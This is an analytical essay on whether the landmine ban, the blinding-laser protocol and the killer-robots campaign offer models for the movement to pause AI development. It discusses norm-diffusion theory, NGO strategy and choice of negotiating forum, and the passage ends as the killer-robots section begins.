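# Landmine and killer-robot campaigns as models for the movement to pause AI

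## The campaigns being compared and the theory behind them

Since 2023 several groups have campaigned for a pause in artificial intelligence, meaning a halt to the development of more capable general AI until developers can meet stated conditions of safety and consent. Some of these groups argue that governments could agree to a halt by treaty, since they have given up weapons that way before. The obvious precedent is the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 (also called the Ottawa Treaty), which bans anti-personnel landmines. A coalition of charities and human rights groups persuaded governments to agree to it in about five years. A second coalition has spent more than a decade seeking a treaty against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, and has not yet won one. Anyone who wants to use these campaigns as models for AI needs to know why the first succeeded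 quickly and the second has not.

### Humanitarian disarmament and its campaigns

Both coalitions practise what campaigners call humanitarian disarmament, which means banning or restricting weapons because of the suffering they cause people, rather than to balance power between states. *Humanitarian Disarmament* (Docherty, Levine-Spound and Osman, 2018), a summary of a conference at Harvard Law School, dates the approach to the mid-1990s and the name to the following decade. The name caught on after Human Rights Watch, a New York-based organisation involved in most of these campaigns, brought them together at a summit in October 2012.

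The treaties in this tradition contain much the same terms: states promise never to make, stockpile, transfer or use a type of weapon, and to destroy the stocks they hold. States also agree to help victims and clear contaminated land. These last two duties make sense only where a weapon has already done damage, so a pause on AI systems that nobody has built yet could include a similar prohibition but little else from these treaties.

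The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) came first. *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* (Williams, 1999), written by its coordinator, describes how a handful of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) began working together in late 1991 and launched the campaign in October 1992. These NGOs had direct experience of mines, which had forced refugee agencies, children's charities and medical relief groups to rearrange their programmes in the countries where they worked. By 1999 the ICBL had grown to more than 1,200 organisations in 80 countries, with no secretariat or central office. Members shared one goal and met regularly to plan, but otherwise did whatever suited their mandate and their country's politics. Canada led willing governments through the Ottawa Process, the negotiations held outside the UN in 1996 and 1997, and 121 governments signed the treaty in December 1997.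 The ICBL and Williams won that year's Nobel Peace Prize, and the Nobel Committee called the campaign "a model for similar processes in the future".

Other campaigners followed the ICBL's example. The Cluster Munition Coalition started in 2003 and had its convention by 2008. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons started in 2007 and got a prohibition treaty in 2017. Its director, Beatrice Fihn, told the Harvard conference that it had modelled its efforts largely on the ICBL's. None of the nine nuclear-armed states had signed the treaty. At the same conference, one participant warned against running humanitarian disarmament like a "wind-up machine", with the same people taking the same tactics to the same governments on one issue after another.

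The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots grew out of these earlier campaigns. NGOs formed it in New York in 2012 and launched it publicly in London in 2013. They wanted a ban on autonomous weapons before armies came to rely on them. Mary Wareham, who spoke for the campaign at Harvard, had worked with Williams in Oslo in September 1997 on the ICBL's responses to the draft Mine Ban Treaty. Docherty and colleagues report that Wareham said the founders had applied the lessons of earlier efforts and wanted a campaign "with one voice and one goal". About six months after the launch, governments agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty forum in Geneva that by custom decides by consensus. In 2018 Wareham thought new law was plausible by the end of 2019, but governments were still discussing the subject when that date arrived.

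### The pause letter and PauseAI

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, organised an open letter in which AI researchers called for a ban on autonomous weapons. On 22 March 2023 it published another open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, immediately and for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange the pause quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, so that systems following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power,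 liability for harm and public money for safety research. They said they were not asking for a halt to AI development in general.

To show that society has held back dangerous technologies before, a footnote to the letter lists human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (which can make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them) and eugenics. It lists no weapons, so the landmine analogy is not part of the document that started the movement. Its examples all come from biology, where scientists and national governments set many of the limits without a global treaty.

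More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but no pause followed. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported six months later that development was still advancing rapidly, though the atmosphere had changed. Voters were telling pollsters that AI worried them, the White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from technology companies, and Britain was about to host a summit on the most advanced models. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, called the voluntary commitments "not nearly up to the task". He had come to see the British summit as the best hope of slowing development, and he cited China's approval process for chatbots as proof that governments can delay the release of AI when they want to.

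It is hard to say how much of the new mood came from the letter. GPT-4 had appeared only days before, and Axios offers a sequence of events more than evidence of cause. In AIPressRoom's *Six months on from the "pause" letter*, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that the key goal had been to "mainstream the conversation", so that privately anxious researchers could speak without fear of ridicule. The letter did not state that goal, and Tegmark, as a founder, has reason to recast an unmet demand as a successful provocation. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the company Inflection AI, accused the drafters of "virtue signaling" and said they had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Other critics complained that the signatories had exaggerated what the models of the day could do.

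The institute has since hardened its demand. In 2025 it published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental work, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. More than 134,000 people have signed. This prohibition is much closer in form to a weapons ban than six months of voluntary restraint is, but it includes conditions for lifting it, whereas the Mine Ban Treaty was meant to be permanent.

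Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023, two months after the open letter. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) traces the group's name to that letter. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, Meindertsma put a job on hold out of worry about existential risk from AI, and the group's first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. PauseAI demands a halt to work on the most advanced AI until such systems are proven safe and can be kept under democratic control. It has since protested at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, in thirteen countries before the Seoul summit of May 2024, and outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025. It has become a network of national organisations that run their own campaigns. In this it somewhat resembles the ICBL, although the ICBL united charities that had staff and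 field programmes, while PauseAI recruits individual volunteers. A separate group, Stop AI, has taken direct action against OpenAI.

### How a new norm spreads among states

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the standard account of how such campaigns change government behaviour. It was written within a year or so of the Mine Ban Treaty and uses landmines as one of its examples. The paper defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as states. It distinguishes the norm from actual behaviour, so a state that breaks a norm can still give evidence that the norm exists. When the United States explained why it had to keep using mines in South Korea, it showed that it recognised a norm against them, because without one it would have had no need to explain.

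In their scheme, a norm's life has three stages. The first is norm emergence, when norm entrepreneurs (people or groups who work to persuade others to accept a new standard of behaviour) try to win over a first set of governments. The classic case is Henry Dunant, the Swiss banker who saw the aftermath of the battle of Solferino in 1859 and went on to help found the Red Cross. Dunant and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war. Entrepreneurs need an organisation and language that makes people see a familiar practice as wrong. Sometimes they also need to behave badly, as the suffragettes did when they broke windows and chained themselves to fences because they were contesting the accepted standards of proper conduct.

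If enough states accept the norm, it reaches a tipping point and a norm cascade begins, in which other states adopt it quickly because enough others already have. States are now moved less by arguments for the norm than by the wish to belong. Governments want to look legitimate, abroad and to their own citizens, and their leaders want other leaders to think well of them. Campaigners, international bodies and states that have already adopted the norm use praise and criticism to press the rest to follow. The last stage is internalisation, when people take the norm so much for granted that they stop arguing about it, just as few governments today debate whether slavery is useful.

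Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point, tentatively, at about a third of all states. Twenty states, roughly a third of those then in existence, had given women the vote by 1930, more than eighty years after the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848; some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years. With landmines everything went faster. Sixty states supported a ban by May 1997, again about a third, and twice as many signed the treaty that December. (Finnemore and Sikkink write that 124 states "ratified" it then, but December 1997 was the signing, for which Williams counts 121 governments.)

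The one-third figure is less useful than it looks. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that scholars have no theory of why norms tip and cannot predict when one will. Both of the cases for which they count states are successes, so we can't tell from them how many other norms reached a third of states and stalled. Many emerging norms never tip. The temperance movement, for example, failed even though it drew on many of the same activists as the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage.

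It also matters which states sign up. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it, and they think that France and Britain, both producers of mines, may have helped to set off the cascade when they came to support the ban in mid-1997. The norm cascaded even though the United States stayed out. Critical states are a bigger problem for the movement to pause AI, because sixty or seventy governments with no leading AI company among them could pass the one-third mark without slowing the training of the most capable models.

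Norms are more likely to succeed when they are clear and specific, and when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm, especially if the chain from cause to injury is short. With landmines the chain is very short, because the mine directly injures the person who steps on it. The harms that pause campaigners fear most lie in the future, at the end of a long and disputed chain of causes, so their case is harder to make.

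### How advocacy networks put pressure on governments

Finnemore and Sikkink explain when states follow a norm, but say less about how a few NGOs get a reluctant government to listen. Kathryn Sikkink and Margaret Keck address that problem in *Activists Beyond Borders*, published the same year. They describe transnational advocacy networks, in which activists in several countries share values and a common language and constantly exchange information. In their best-known idea, the boomerang, activists whose own government ignores them pass information to allies abroad. The allies lobby their own governments and international organisations, which then put pressure on the first government.

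The networks apply pressure in four main ways. They move credible information quickly to where it will have most effect. They use symbols and stories to make a distant problem vivid. They find someone stronger than themselves, such as a donor government, to press the target. And they hold the powerful to promises already on record. PauseAI used this last method when it protested outside Google DeepMind and accused the company of breaking its own safety commitments, although the target was a firm and not a state.

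*From Santiago to Seattle* (Drake 2000) reports a lecture in which Sikkink said that information technology speeds networks up but does not drive them, and that none she had studied had started solely on the internet. In the landmine case, she gave face-to-face meetings between activists and Canadian diplomats as much weight as technology. Williams agrees, and adds that the ICBL ran mostly on fax and telephone until well into 1996. Sikkink was speaking before social media existed, so her finding may not hold for a movement that started in 2023. The rest of the theory is also dated. In a 2022 essay collection intended to revise the boomerang model, Pallas and Bloodgood argue that advocates have become more varied and that NGOs from rich northern countries, the mainstay of the landmine campaign, have lost influence.

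### Three families of strategy

Political scientists who compare weapons campaigns group campaigners' tools by whether they target the issue, the actors or the institution.

Campaigners work on an issue by choosing how to describe it. Framing emphasises the features that will move an audience, and a good frame is simple, concrete and emotional. Opponents of incendiary weapons, for example, talked about burning Vietnamese children. Grafting attaches the new norm to one that people already accept. Campaigners called cluster munitions de facto landmines, and a much older prohibition on poison strengthened the ban on chemical weapons. Grafting can also go wrong. Finnemore and Sikkink note that opponents of female genital mutilation made little progress while people called the practice female circumcision. Much of this work aims at stigmatisation, which means making a weapon or practice so shameful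 that people avoid it even where it is legal or useful. That requires a fairly sharp line between what is shameful and what is not. The pause letter's line was GPT-4, a commercial product that newer models soon surpassed.

New campaigns usually start by seeking support from gatekeeper organisations, the established bodies whose backing decides whether a cause gets international attention. For weapons, these have been Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Negotiations followed when they took up small arms, but there were none on depleted uranium, which they did not take up. However, gatekeepers may just be good at spotting causes that would have succeeded anyway. Campaigners then put pressure on governments' reputations by mobilising the public and shaming governments that resist. They also lobby, using expert evidence and draft policies to change what governments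 believe. Coalitions let groups with different strengths divide the work, so that one can supply field data while another uses its access to ministers.

On the institutional side, campaigners decide where states should negotiate. They can pick the most promising existing forum, try to change its rules, or try to move the talks from a blocked forum to one with better rules, which is called a venue shift. This choice can decide the outcome, because one determined government can hold up a treaty in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where custom requires consensus, while the landmine and cluster-munition negotiations moved to forums where two-thirds of the states could carry a vote. The pause groups have barely reached this question. The signatories of the 2023 letter addressed companies first and governments second, and PauseAI has protested outside summits that had no mandate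 to negotiate a treaty.

The scheme works best as a checklist of tools used in campaigns that won. It does not rank the tools or specify which combination would be enough, so it leaves open which of them would work on AI. There are four competing views on that question.

Some supporters of a treaty want governments that already favour limits to negotiate first, as happened with landmines, and to draw the rest in later. Others reply that the United States and China must agree before a treaty can restrain the most capable systems. Advocates of mass protest at home think neither kind of treaty will come until voters force the governments of the leading AI countries to want one. Some people reject weapons bans as a model altogether, because general AI has too many uses, and too many willing users, for anyone to treat it like a landmine.

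## How the bans on landmines and blinding lasers were won

All four views rest on some account of how the landmine ban came about. Charities shamed governments into giving up a cruel weapon, as in the popular version, but they also had to dispute the military case for mines and help find a forum where opponents could not block a ban. Governments banned blinding lasers in the same years by a different route, with much less public pressure and with the support of the United States.

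### An ordinary weapon

When armies first used anti-personnel mines in the nineteenth century, critics called them barbarous and cowardly, but the objection faded. By the late twentieth century, mines were legal and armies considered them defensive and indispensable, as Rosert and Sauer recount in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2020), a comparison of the mine and laser bans with the later campaign against autonomous weapons. The political scientist Richard Price, whose 1998 article *Reversing the Gun Sights* is a standard study of the mine taboo, described mines as weapons "of no particular ill repute".

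Governments had restricted mines once, in a protocol to the CCW in 1980. It was weak, and fifteen years later only 52 states had ratified it. Rutherford (2000), in *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda*, writes that even in 1994 every state still accepted that mines were legal. (Rutherford is a mine survivor who testified at a US Senate hearing on the subject that year, so he writes as a participant as well as a political scientist.)

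By then armies and militias were using mines differently. Earlier, regular armies had laid them to protect positions or steer an enemy into a field of fire, and most of the casualties were soldiers. From the Vietnam War onwards, poorly trained forces in long civil wars scattered cheap mines where people lived and farmed, and seldom mapped them. In Afghanistan, guerrillas used them to drive people off the land. Aid workers, surgeons and human rights researchers saw the results before arms-control diplomats did.

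In January 1991 one of these groups, the Women's Commission for Refugee Women and Children, told the US Senate about mine survivors in the camps on the Cambodian border and asked for a ban. Rutherford thinks this was the first time anyone in the United States had publicly treated mines as a humanitarian matter instead of a military one. Later that year the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation and the German medical charity Medico International decided to build an international campaign. Handicap International, Human Rights Watch, the Mines Advisory Group and Physicians for Human Rights joined them as founders of the ICBL.

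The ICBL demanded a total ban and more money for mine clearance and for victims, according to the Nobel Prize's short history, *International Campaign to Ban Landmines*. The six founders, all from Western Europe or the United States, formed the steering committee. Campaigns from Afghanistan, Cambodia, Kenya and South Africa joined the committee only in 1996 and 1997.

### Hospital data and photographs

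Campaigners first had to show that landmines were a problem, because nobody had measured the harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Asia Watch and Physicians for Human Rights published figures from field hospitals. According to Rosert and Sauer, these showed for the first time how many people mines were injuring and in how many countries. A 1991 study counted more than 30,000 amputees among Cambodia's 8.5 million people, and another 5,000 in the border camps. ICRC hospitals needed about 103 units of blood for every hundred mine injuries, compared with 45 for every hundred wounded patients overall. Campaigners told governments that mines killed or maimed more than 26,000 people a year, and that four in five of the victims were civilians.

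The campaign accompanied these numbers with photographs and personal stories of survivors in its leaflets and exhibitions. It also brought survivors to international conferences, and friendly governments then retold their stories in speeches. Rutherford thinks this was perhaps the main reason the issue moved so fast. Governments that opposed a ban never really disputed the suffering. They expressed sympathy for the victims and then explained why they needed the weapon, which was an awkward position to hold in public.

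Some estimates of the number of mines were too high. The first estimate for Afghanistan was 35 million, later cut to a round 10 million, but even that would have required Soviet forces to lay 3,000 mines a day for nine years. A Red Cross deminer calculated that reaching the accepted total for Angola would have taken four jumbo jets full of mines every day for twenty years. Early reports said Iraq had laid 9 million mines around the Gulf War, but a later survey found about 1.7 million. Rosert and Sauer add that campaigners presented civilians as the most likely victims despite data to the contrary.

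Journalists and officials repeated these figures without checking them, and few people challenged them seriously until the months before the treaty was signed. By then the errors hardly mattered to the campaign, because anyone who doubted the figures could still visit a hospital in Phnom Penh and see the injuries. Campaigners who warn about a technology's future effects have no such evidence to point to if their numbers turn out to be wrong.

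### The military case

Compassion alone would probably not have been enough, because defence ministries could reply that mines saved their own soldiers' lives. Without denying that mines were sometimes useful, the ICBL argued that they were not useful enough to justify the harm, which is a legal argument as well as a moral one. The 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions obliges an attacker to weigh the expected military gain against the expected harm to civilians. A commander who lays a mine cannot make that comparison, because it may explode years later under someone who was not yet born when it was laid.

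Campaigners also said that mines were indiscriminate, and their opponents had a better answer to this charge. Robert Sherman, of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, pointed out that no shell, bomb or missile could distinguish a child from a soldier either. But he conceded that mines differed in one respect, because they went on causing casualties long after a war had ended.

The campaign then sought support from military officers. Serving and retired officers from eight countries met to consider the ICRC's 1996 study, *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?*, and agreed unanimously on its conclusions. According to the ICRC, the mines that armies and insurgents had used since 1940 had made little or no difference to the outcome of hostilities. In April 1996 the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation bought a full page of the *New York Times* for an open letter to President Clinton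 in which fifteen retired commanders supported a ban. They included Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition in the Gulf War. South Africa's defence minister later told Rutherford that Schwarzkopf's signature had weighed heavily in his government's decision.

This evidence was open to question, since the ICRC was already campaigning for a ban when it convened the officers, and a weapon that does not decide wars can still save a patrol or hold a border. Even without settling the matter, it gave ministers who wanted to sign something to quote against their own generals. Ten officers from another group of countries reviewed the study in 2004 and, according to the ICRC, reaffirmed it. The argument has since reopened, with several European states leaving the treaty. *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare?*, by two ICRC specialists, Tollefsen and Evans, makes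 the case against mines again.

### How the taboo was built

Price asked how a weapon that almost every army used could become disgraceful within a few years. Much of his answer is that campaigners compared mines to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which were already disgraceful. They argued that mines, like those weapons, threatened large numbers of people, killed indiscriminately, and soon escaped the control of whoever released them. If mines belonged in the same category, restricting how armies used them would not be enough, just as few people would be satisfied with rules for using nerve gas. NGOs supported the comparison by claiming that mines had killed and maimed more people than all three of those classes of weapon combined.

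This is grafting, and in the landmine campaign it helped turn a demand for better rules into a demand for a total ban. The shift was easier because, after the Cold War, governments had begun to talk about the security of individuals as well as states. Mines that had once guarded borders now looked like a danger to the people living near them.

Price also stresses who decided whether a weapon was acceptable. For most of the century, military staffs had made that judgment. In Rutherford's summary of Price, NGOs made mines illegitimate by moving some of that authority away from states. They could do so because they had information that governments lacked, and because any government that banned mines on its own made it harder for the others to call their policy normal. Belgium was the first to ban them, in March 1995.

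As Rutherford reads him, Price did not think that moral argument alone created the taboo against landmines. Rutherford takes him to imply that mines had already lost some of their military value, so many states could give them up without damaging their interests.

### Shame, praise and celebrity

When the CCW's first review conference opened in Vienna in September 1995, the ICBL began publishing lists of governments and giving them to the press. Some lists shamed states that opposed a ban, and a "good guy" list praised those that supported one. Lists cost little to produce and suit a forum where diplomats expect to work unobserved. The "good guy" list also gave undecided governments something to gain by supporting a ban, which condemnation alone would not have done.

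Well-known people took the argument into national politics. Senator Patrick Leahy, who had met injured children in Central America, worked with the Vietnam veterans to get a US ban on exporting mines through Congress in 1992. The Senate voted 100 to 0 to extend it the next year. In January 1997 Diana, Princess of Wales, visited Angola with the British Red Cross and called for a total ban. This contradicted British policy, and one official called her a "loose cannon", but within months Britain supported a ban too.

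Rutherford gives Diana and the NGOs behind her trips much of the credit for Britain's change of position. But Labour had promised a ban in its election platform before it won power that May. The new government at first kept the right to use mines in exceptional circumstances, then dropped the exception. The publicity may have done no more than make that exception hard to keep. Britain's move mattered abroad because the United States, which had held the same position, lost its most useful ally.

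Public opinion had much less effect elsewhere. In 1996 Gallup asked people in 21 countries whether they wanted their government to sign a treaty banning mines. Support ranged from 58 per cent in Japan to 92 per cent in Denmark. Japan signed, but Russia, India and the United States did not, although support there was 83, 82 and 60 per cent respectively.

### The failure in the CCW

The review conference was supposed to strengthen the 1980 protocol. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that nearly 70 NGOs followed the proceedings. The ICRC, which normally speaks to governments in private, had launched the first public media campaign in its history. *The Banning of Anti-personnel Landmines*, a book on the ICRC's part in the treaty, puts the campaign's potential audience at over 700 million people.

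None of this overcame the custom of deciding by consensus. Russia, China, India and the United States said they still needed mines, and wanted to discuss restrictions instead of a ban. NGOs had been able to address the preparatory meetings and submit papers, but they could attend the sessions of the conference itself only as members of a government's delegation. Canada included its own campaigners in its delegation. The amended protocol, adopted in May 1996, distinguished anti-personnel from anti-tank mines and "smart" from "dumb" ones, and left all of them legal under certain conditions.

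The other UN forum, the Conference on Disarmament, also works by consensus. When governments tried to put landmines on its agenda in 1997, Mexico blocked them on its own. Several major powers still preferred these two bodies, presumably because the consensus rule gave each of them a veto.

### The rules of the Ottawa Process

While the CCW talks were failing, the ICBL asked governments that wanted a ban to identify themselves and meet separately. They held their first meetings with campaigners in Geneva in the spring of 1996. Williams recalls that the meetings felt tentative, and that some NGOs feared governments would take over the effort to weaken it. At the third meeting, on the day the review conference closed, Canada offered to host a strategy conference in October.

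Governments went to Ottawa expecting to draft a plan, and signed a declaration in favour of a ban. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then challenged them to negotiate a treaty within a year. Even the governments that sincerely wanted a ban were "horrified", in Williams's word. But the governments had just signed the declaration, so they could hardly refuse.

Three rules then shaped the talks. Only states that explicitly supported a ban had full voting rights, so a government could not join to argue for something weaker. Other states could attend as observers, as the NGOs did. If the members failed to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority could decide, so no single state could hold up the text. The signing was set for December 1997, which made delay much less useful as a tactic.

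The process needed both self-selection and majority voting. A majority vote among all the world's states might still have produced a compromise full of exceptions, because many governments were undecided, and without majority voting each of the willing states would have had a veto. Rosert and Sauer stress that broad agreement on a ban had formed before the talks left the CCW, so Canada was giving an existing majority a forum where it could act. Meetings in several capitals and regional conferences in Asia, Africa, Europe and Latin America then brought in more governments.

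China, India and Russia stayed away. The United States joined late, for the final drafting in Oslo in September 1997, and presented five demands as a take-it-or-leave-it package: an exception for Korea, a delay before the treaty took effect, a definition that would exclude its systems combining anti-tank and anti-personnel mines, stronger verification, and a right to withdraw in a national emergency. The other states rejected these demands, which could have stopped the treaty in the CCW. According to Williams, the negotiators finished with a stronger text than the draft they started with. The whole process took 14 months.

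Besides lacking the largest armies, the Ottawa treaty had the drawback of leaving out intrusive inspections. NGOs supported the omission because they wanted as many signatures as possible to set against the great powers' opposition. Rutherford defends it by arguing that a state which cheats on a mine ban gains little, so its neighbours can tolerate some uncertainty, whereas hidden cheating on a nuclear ban could be disastrous. His reasoning implies that a fast agreement with few inspections is suited only to things that do not give a cheat a decisive advantage, which limits how far the treaty can be copied.

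### The ban on blinding lasers

Armies had been interested in lasers since the 1960s, mainly for measuring distances and guiding weapons. A strong enough beam can also destroy a tank's optical sensors or the eyes of the person looking through them. Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. A memo from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014), which studied the episode as a precedent for its own cause, describes how Sweden raised the issue at ICRC meetings in Lucerne and Lugano in the mid-1970s, under the heading of future weapons. That heading made lasers seem less urgent than napalm, which was already burning people.

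Sweden tried again in 1986, with Switzerland, at an international Red Cross conference. In *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, Doswald-Beck (1996), a senior lawyer at the ICRC, gives an inside account of what followed. A few interested states objected to the draft, and most of the rest thought such weapons were science fiction.

The ICRC responded by holding four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. At the first, specialists in lasers, eye medicine, psychology and law discussed whether anyone was likely to make blinding laser weapons on any scale. The second covered what battlefield lasers do to the eye. The third compared blindness with other war injuries, because governments that opposed regulation kept saying that it was better to be blind than dead. The fourth covered the law. The experts disagreed about whether existing rules already made blinding by laser illegal, but the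 great majority recommended a new protocol to the CCW, and the ICRC sent the full findings to every government.

Rosert and Sauer say that, unlike the landmine campaign, the ICRC's campaign against blinding lasers used expertise to persuade governments instead of mobilising the public or openly shaming them. That is broadly right, though Doswald-Beck describes more publicity than this suggests. By 1994 the review conference looked likely to require consensus, which would let a handful of states block a protocol. The ICRC therefore published an eight-page brochure with a picture of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War on its cover. It also lobbied ministries through national Red Cross societies and enlisted the World Medical Association and organisations of blind people and veterans. During the conference it told reporters about an American soldier blinded in the Gulf War, whom Ratnasabapathy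 (1995), in *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now*, described as one of the first known victims. The campaign had nothing like the ICBL's lists, however.

In January 1995, at the last preparatory meeting, 25 countries spoke in favour of a protocol and only the United States opposed having one at all. That spring a Chinese company, Norinco, offered a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair. Its sales leaflet listed injuring an enemy's eyes among the device's main uses. The US Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could burn a retina from 3,000 feet. Doswald-Beck thinks these developments helped, because ministries could no longer believe that the problem was decades away. In May Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes. Its report, along with press coverage and further approaches from the ICRC, prompted the Pentagon to review its policy.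 In July 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, in support of a ban.

On 1 September, three weeks before the conference, Perry announced that the United States would prohibit lasers designed to blind people permanently and would support negotiations on a ban. Rosert and Sauer describe the country as a leading supporter from then on. But the policy covered only "unenhanced vision", so it left out lasers aimed at someone using binoculars or a gunsight. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) concluded that officials had written the policy so that every existing American programme could continue. The day before the announcement, the army had signed a contract for fifty of the rifle-mounted lasers.

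The committee's chairman set aside four half-days for the negotiations, and a small group of states settled the main wording in one of them. France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of war, whatever the weapon. Britain and the United States wanted to prohibit only weapons made for that purpose, and their view prevailed. Many governments said they would have preferred a stricter ban. The protocol, adopted on 13 October 1995, bans lasers "specifically designed" to blind the naked eye permanently, whether that is their only combat function or one of several. According to the ICRC's legal casebook, the naked eye includes an eye behind ordinary glasses. States may not use these weapons or transfer them to anyone. Human Rights Watch had also asked for a ban on producing them, but did not get it.

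The blinding laser protocol is the only outright ban on a weapon that states have negotiated inside the CCW, and they agreed to it before any army had brought such weapons into general use. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament organisation, reported that blinding lasers had been on the verge of large-scale production. This timing makes the protocol a closer precedent than the Mine Ban Treaty for pause campaigners, who want to stop a technology before it does its damage. But a pause would have to restrain the technology itself, while the protocol banned only a single use of lasers, which most armies said they had never wanted. Armies kept their laser rangefinders and target designators.

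### What the two successes had in common

Landmines take off legs and blinding lasers destroy eyes. People recognise and fear these injuries, and a doctor can say what caused them. Campaigners could say simply that mines maim civilians and that blinding is cruel. Lawyers could also define both weapons, though with some difficulty. In 1997 the Pentagon tried to reclassify some of its anti-personnel mines as parts of anti-tank systems, and the laser protocol has to rely on what a device was designed for, because a rangefinder can also blind someone.

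Neither weapon was worth much to the states that gave it up. The case against the military value of mines rested on the officers' study. Human Rights Watch found that the United States had spent more than $400 million on laser research and testing without fully fielding one system. Interviews with people in the programmes suggested that the lasers would add little on a modern battlefield. Both efforts also had governments willing to lead. Sweden kept raising the laser question for two decades, France requested the review conference, and Canada took the risk of setting a deadline.

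These features are not a recipe, because a comparison of two successes leaves out any weapons that share them and remain legal.

At the review conference, the same governments, under the same consensus custom, agreed to ban blinding lasers but could not agree to ban mines. So consensus does not rule out a prohibition, but it gives a veto to any state that badly wants to keep the weapon. By October 1995 no powerful state was prepared to say it wanted to keep blinding lasers. Nearly every army had mines, and several large armies meant to keep them.

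That difference largely explains the two campaigns' methods. The ICRC needed every major power to agree, so it gave governments evidence and time, and the protocol's supporters had to accept narrow wording. After giving up on the CCW, the ICBL needed only a large group of willing states. It could therefore embarrass the rest, and it got a total ban that they did not sign. The laser campaign was also harder because it sought to protect soldiers. Officials readily accepted in principle that war should spare civilians, but many doubted that there were limits on the harm one soldier could do to another in combat.

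### The campaign or the end of the Cold War?

Both bans came within a few years of the Soviet Union's collapse, which may have helped them more than any campaigner did. Williams lists it first among the conditions for the ICBL's success. Two superpowers no longer dominated diplomacy, and governments could turn to problems other than avoiding nuclear war. NGOs could also reach heavily mined countries that had been closed to them. A Canadian official who worked on the landmine treaty said that negotiators had nothing else on the arms-control agenda to distract them.

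Rutherford accepts most of this but denies that it is a full explanation, because the end of the Cold War does not show why governments took up mines rather than child soldiers or another worthy cause. That is a fair point about how the issue was chosen, but it leaves open whether the same campaign could have won in 1985. Rutherford also notes that mines spread through Afghanistan and Cambodia in the 1980s without international reaction, and that governments changed their behaviour only after NGOs took up the issue. But the NGOs did so just as the Cold War ended, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of their campaign from the effect of the Cold War's end.

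The timing of individual decisions is better evidence that the campaign mattered. The Cold War was over by 1992, but Belgium did not change its policy until 1995, and South Africa and Britain did not change theirs until 1997. In South Africa, a coalition of more than a hundred NGOs had been pressing ministers, many of whom were old allies from the struggle against apartheid. The end of the Cold War cannot explain why these governments acted when they did. Local pressure might, though South Africa and Britain had both changed governments first.

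Realist scholars, who expect states to follow their security interests, would say that governments signed if they did not need mines. The regional figures for March 1999 fit this quite well. In the Middle East and North Africa, 12 of 17 states had stayed out of the treaty, as had 21 of 35 in Asia and the Pacific, compared with 4 of 43 in Europe and Central Asia and 2 of 35 in the Americas. Rutherford answers that eight of the twelve biggest producers and exporters of the previous thirty years had signed and stopped making mines, so some signatories did have something to give up. But he also says most signatories gave up nothing they needed for their defence, which concedes much of the realist argument.

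Rutherford ultimately calls the claim that states signed because of the NGOs' work "hypothetical". He has strong evidence that campaigners put mines on the agenda and shaped how governments talked about them, but weaker evidence about why any particular government signed. Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, reviews a wider range of security campaigns and gives a preliminary list of what success requires: governments unsure of their own policy, an issue that campaigners can recast, substantial resources and strategic partners. Governments had a good deal of uncertainty about their policy in the early 1990s.

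The laser ban does not settle the question either. Sweden's proposal failed in the 1970s and again in 1986, and succeeded in 1995, but by then the ICRC's expert findings and Norinco's sales leaflet had also appeared. The closest thing to a test from the Cold War is the 1980 protocol on mines. The ICRC had worked for it throughout the previous decade, with expert meetings but no public campaign, and almost nobody noticed the protocol.

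## How the killer-robots campaign reused the landmine strategy

Doctors and aid workers began the campaign against landmines after seeing what mines did to people, whereas the campaign against autonomous weapons began among academics worried about machines that armies had mostly not built yet. According to Rosert and Sauer, scholars were already warning about military uses of AI in the early 2000s, and in 2009 some of them formed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). For the next few years they spoke mainly to other experts.

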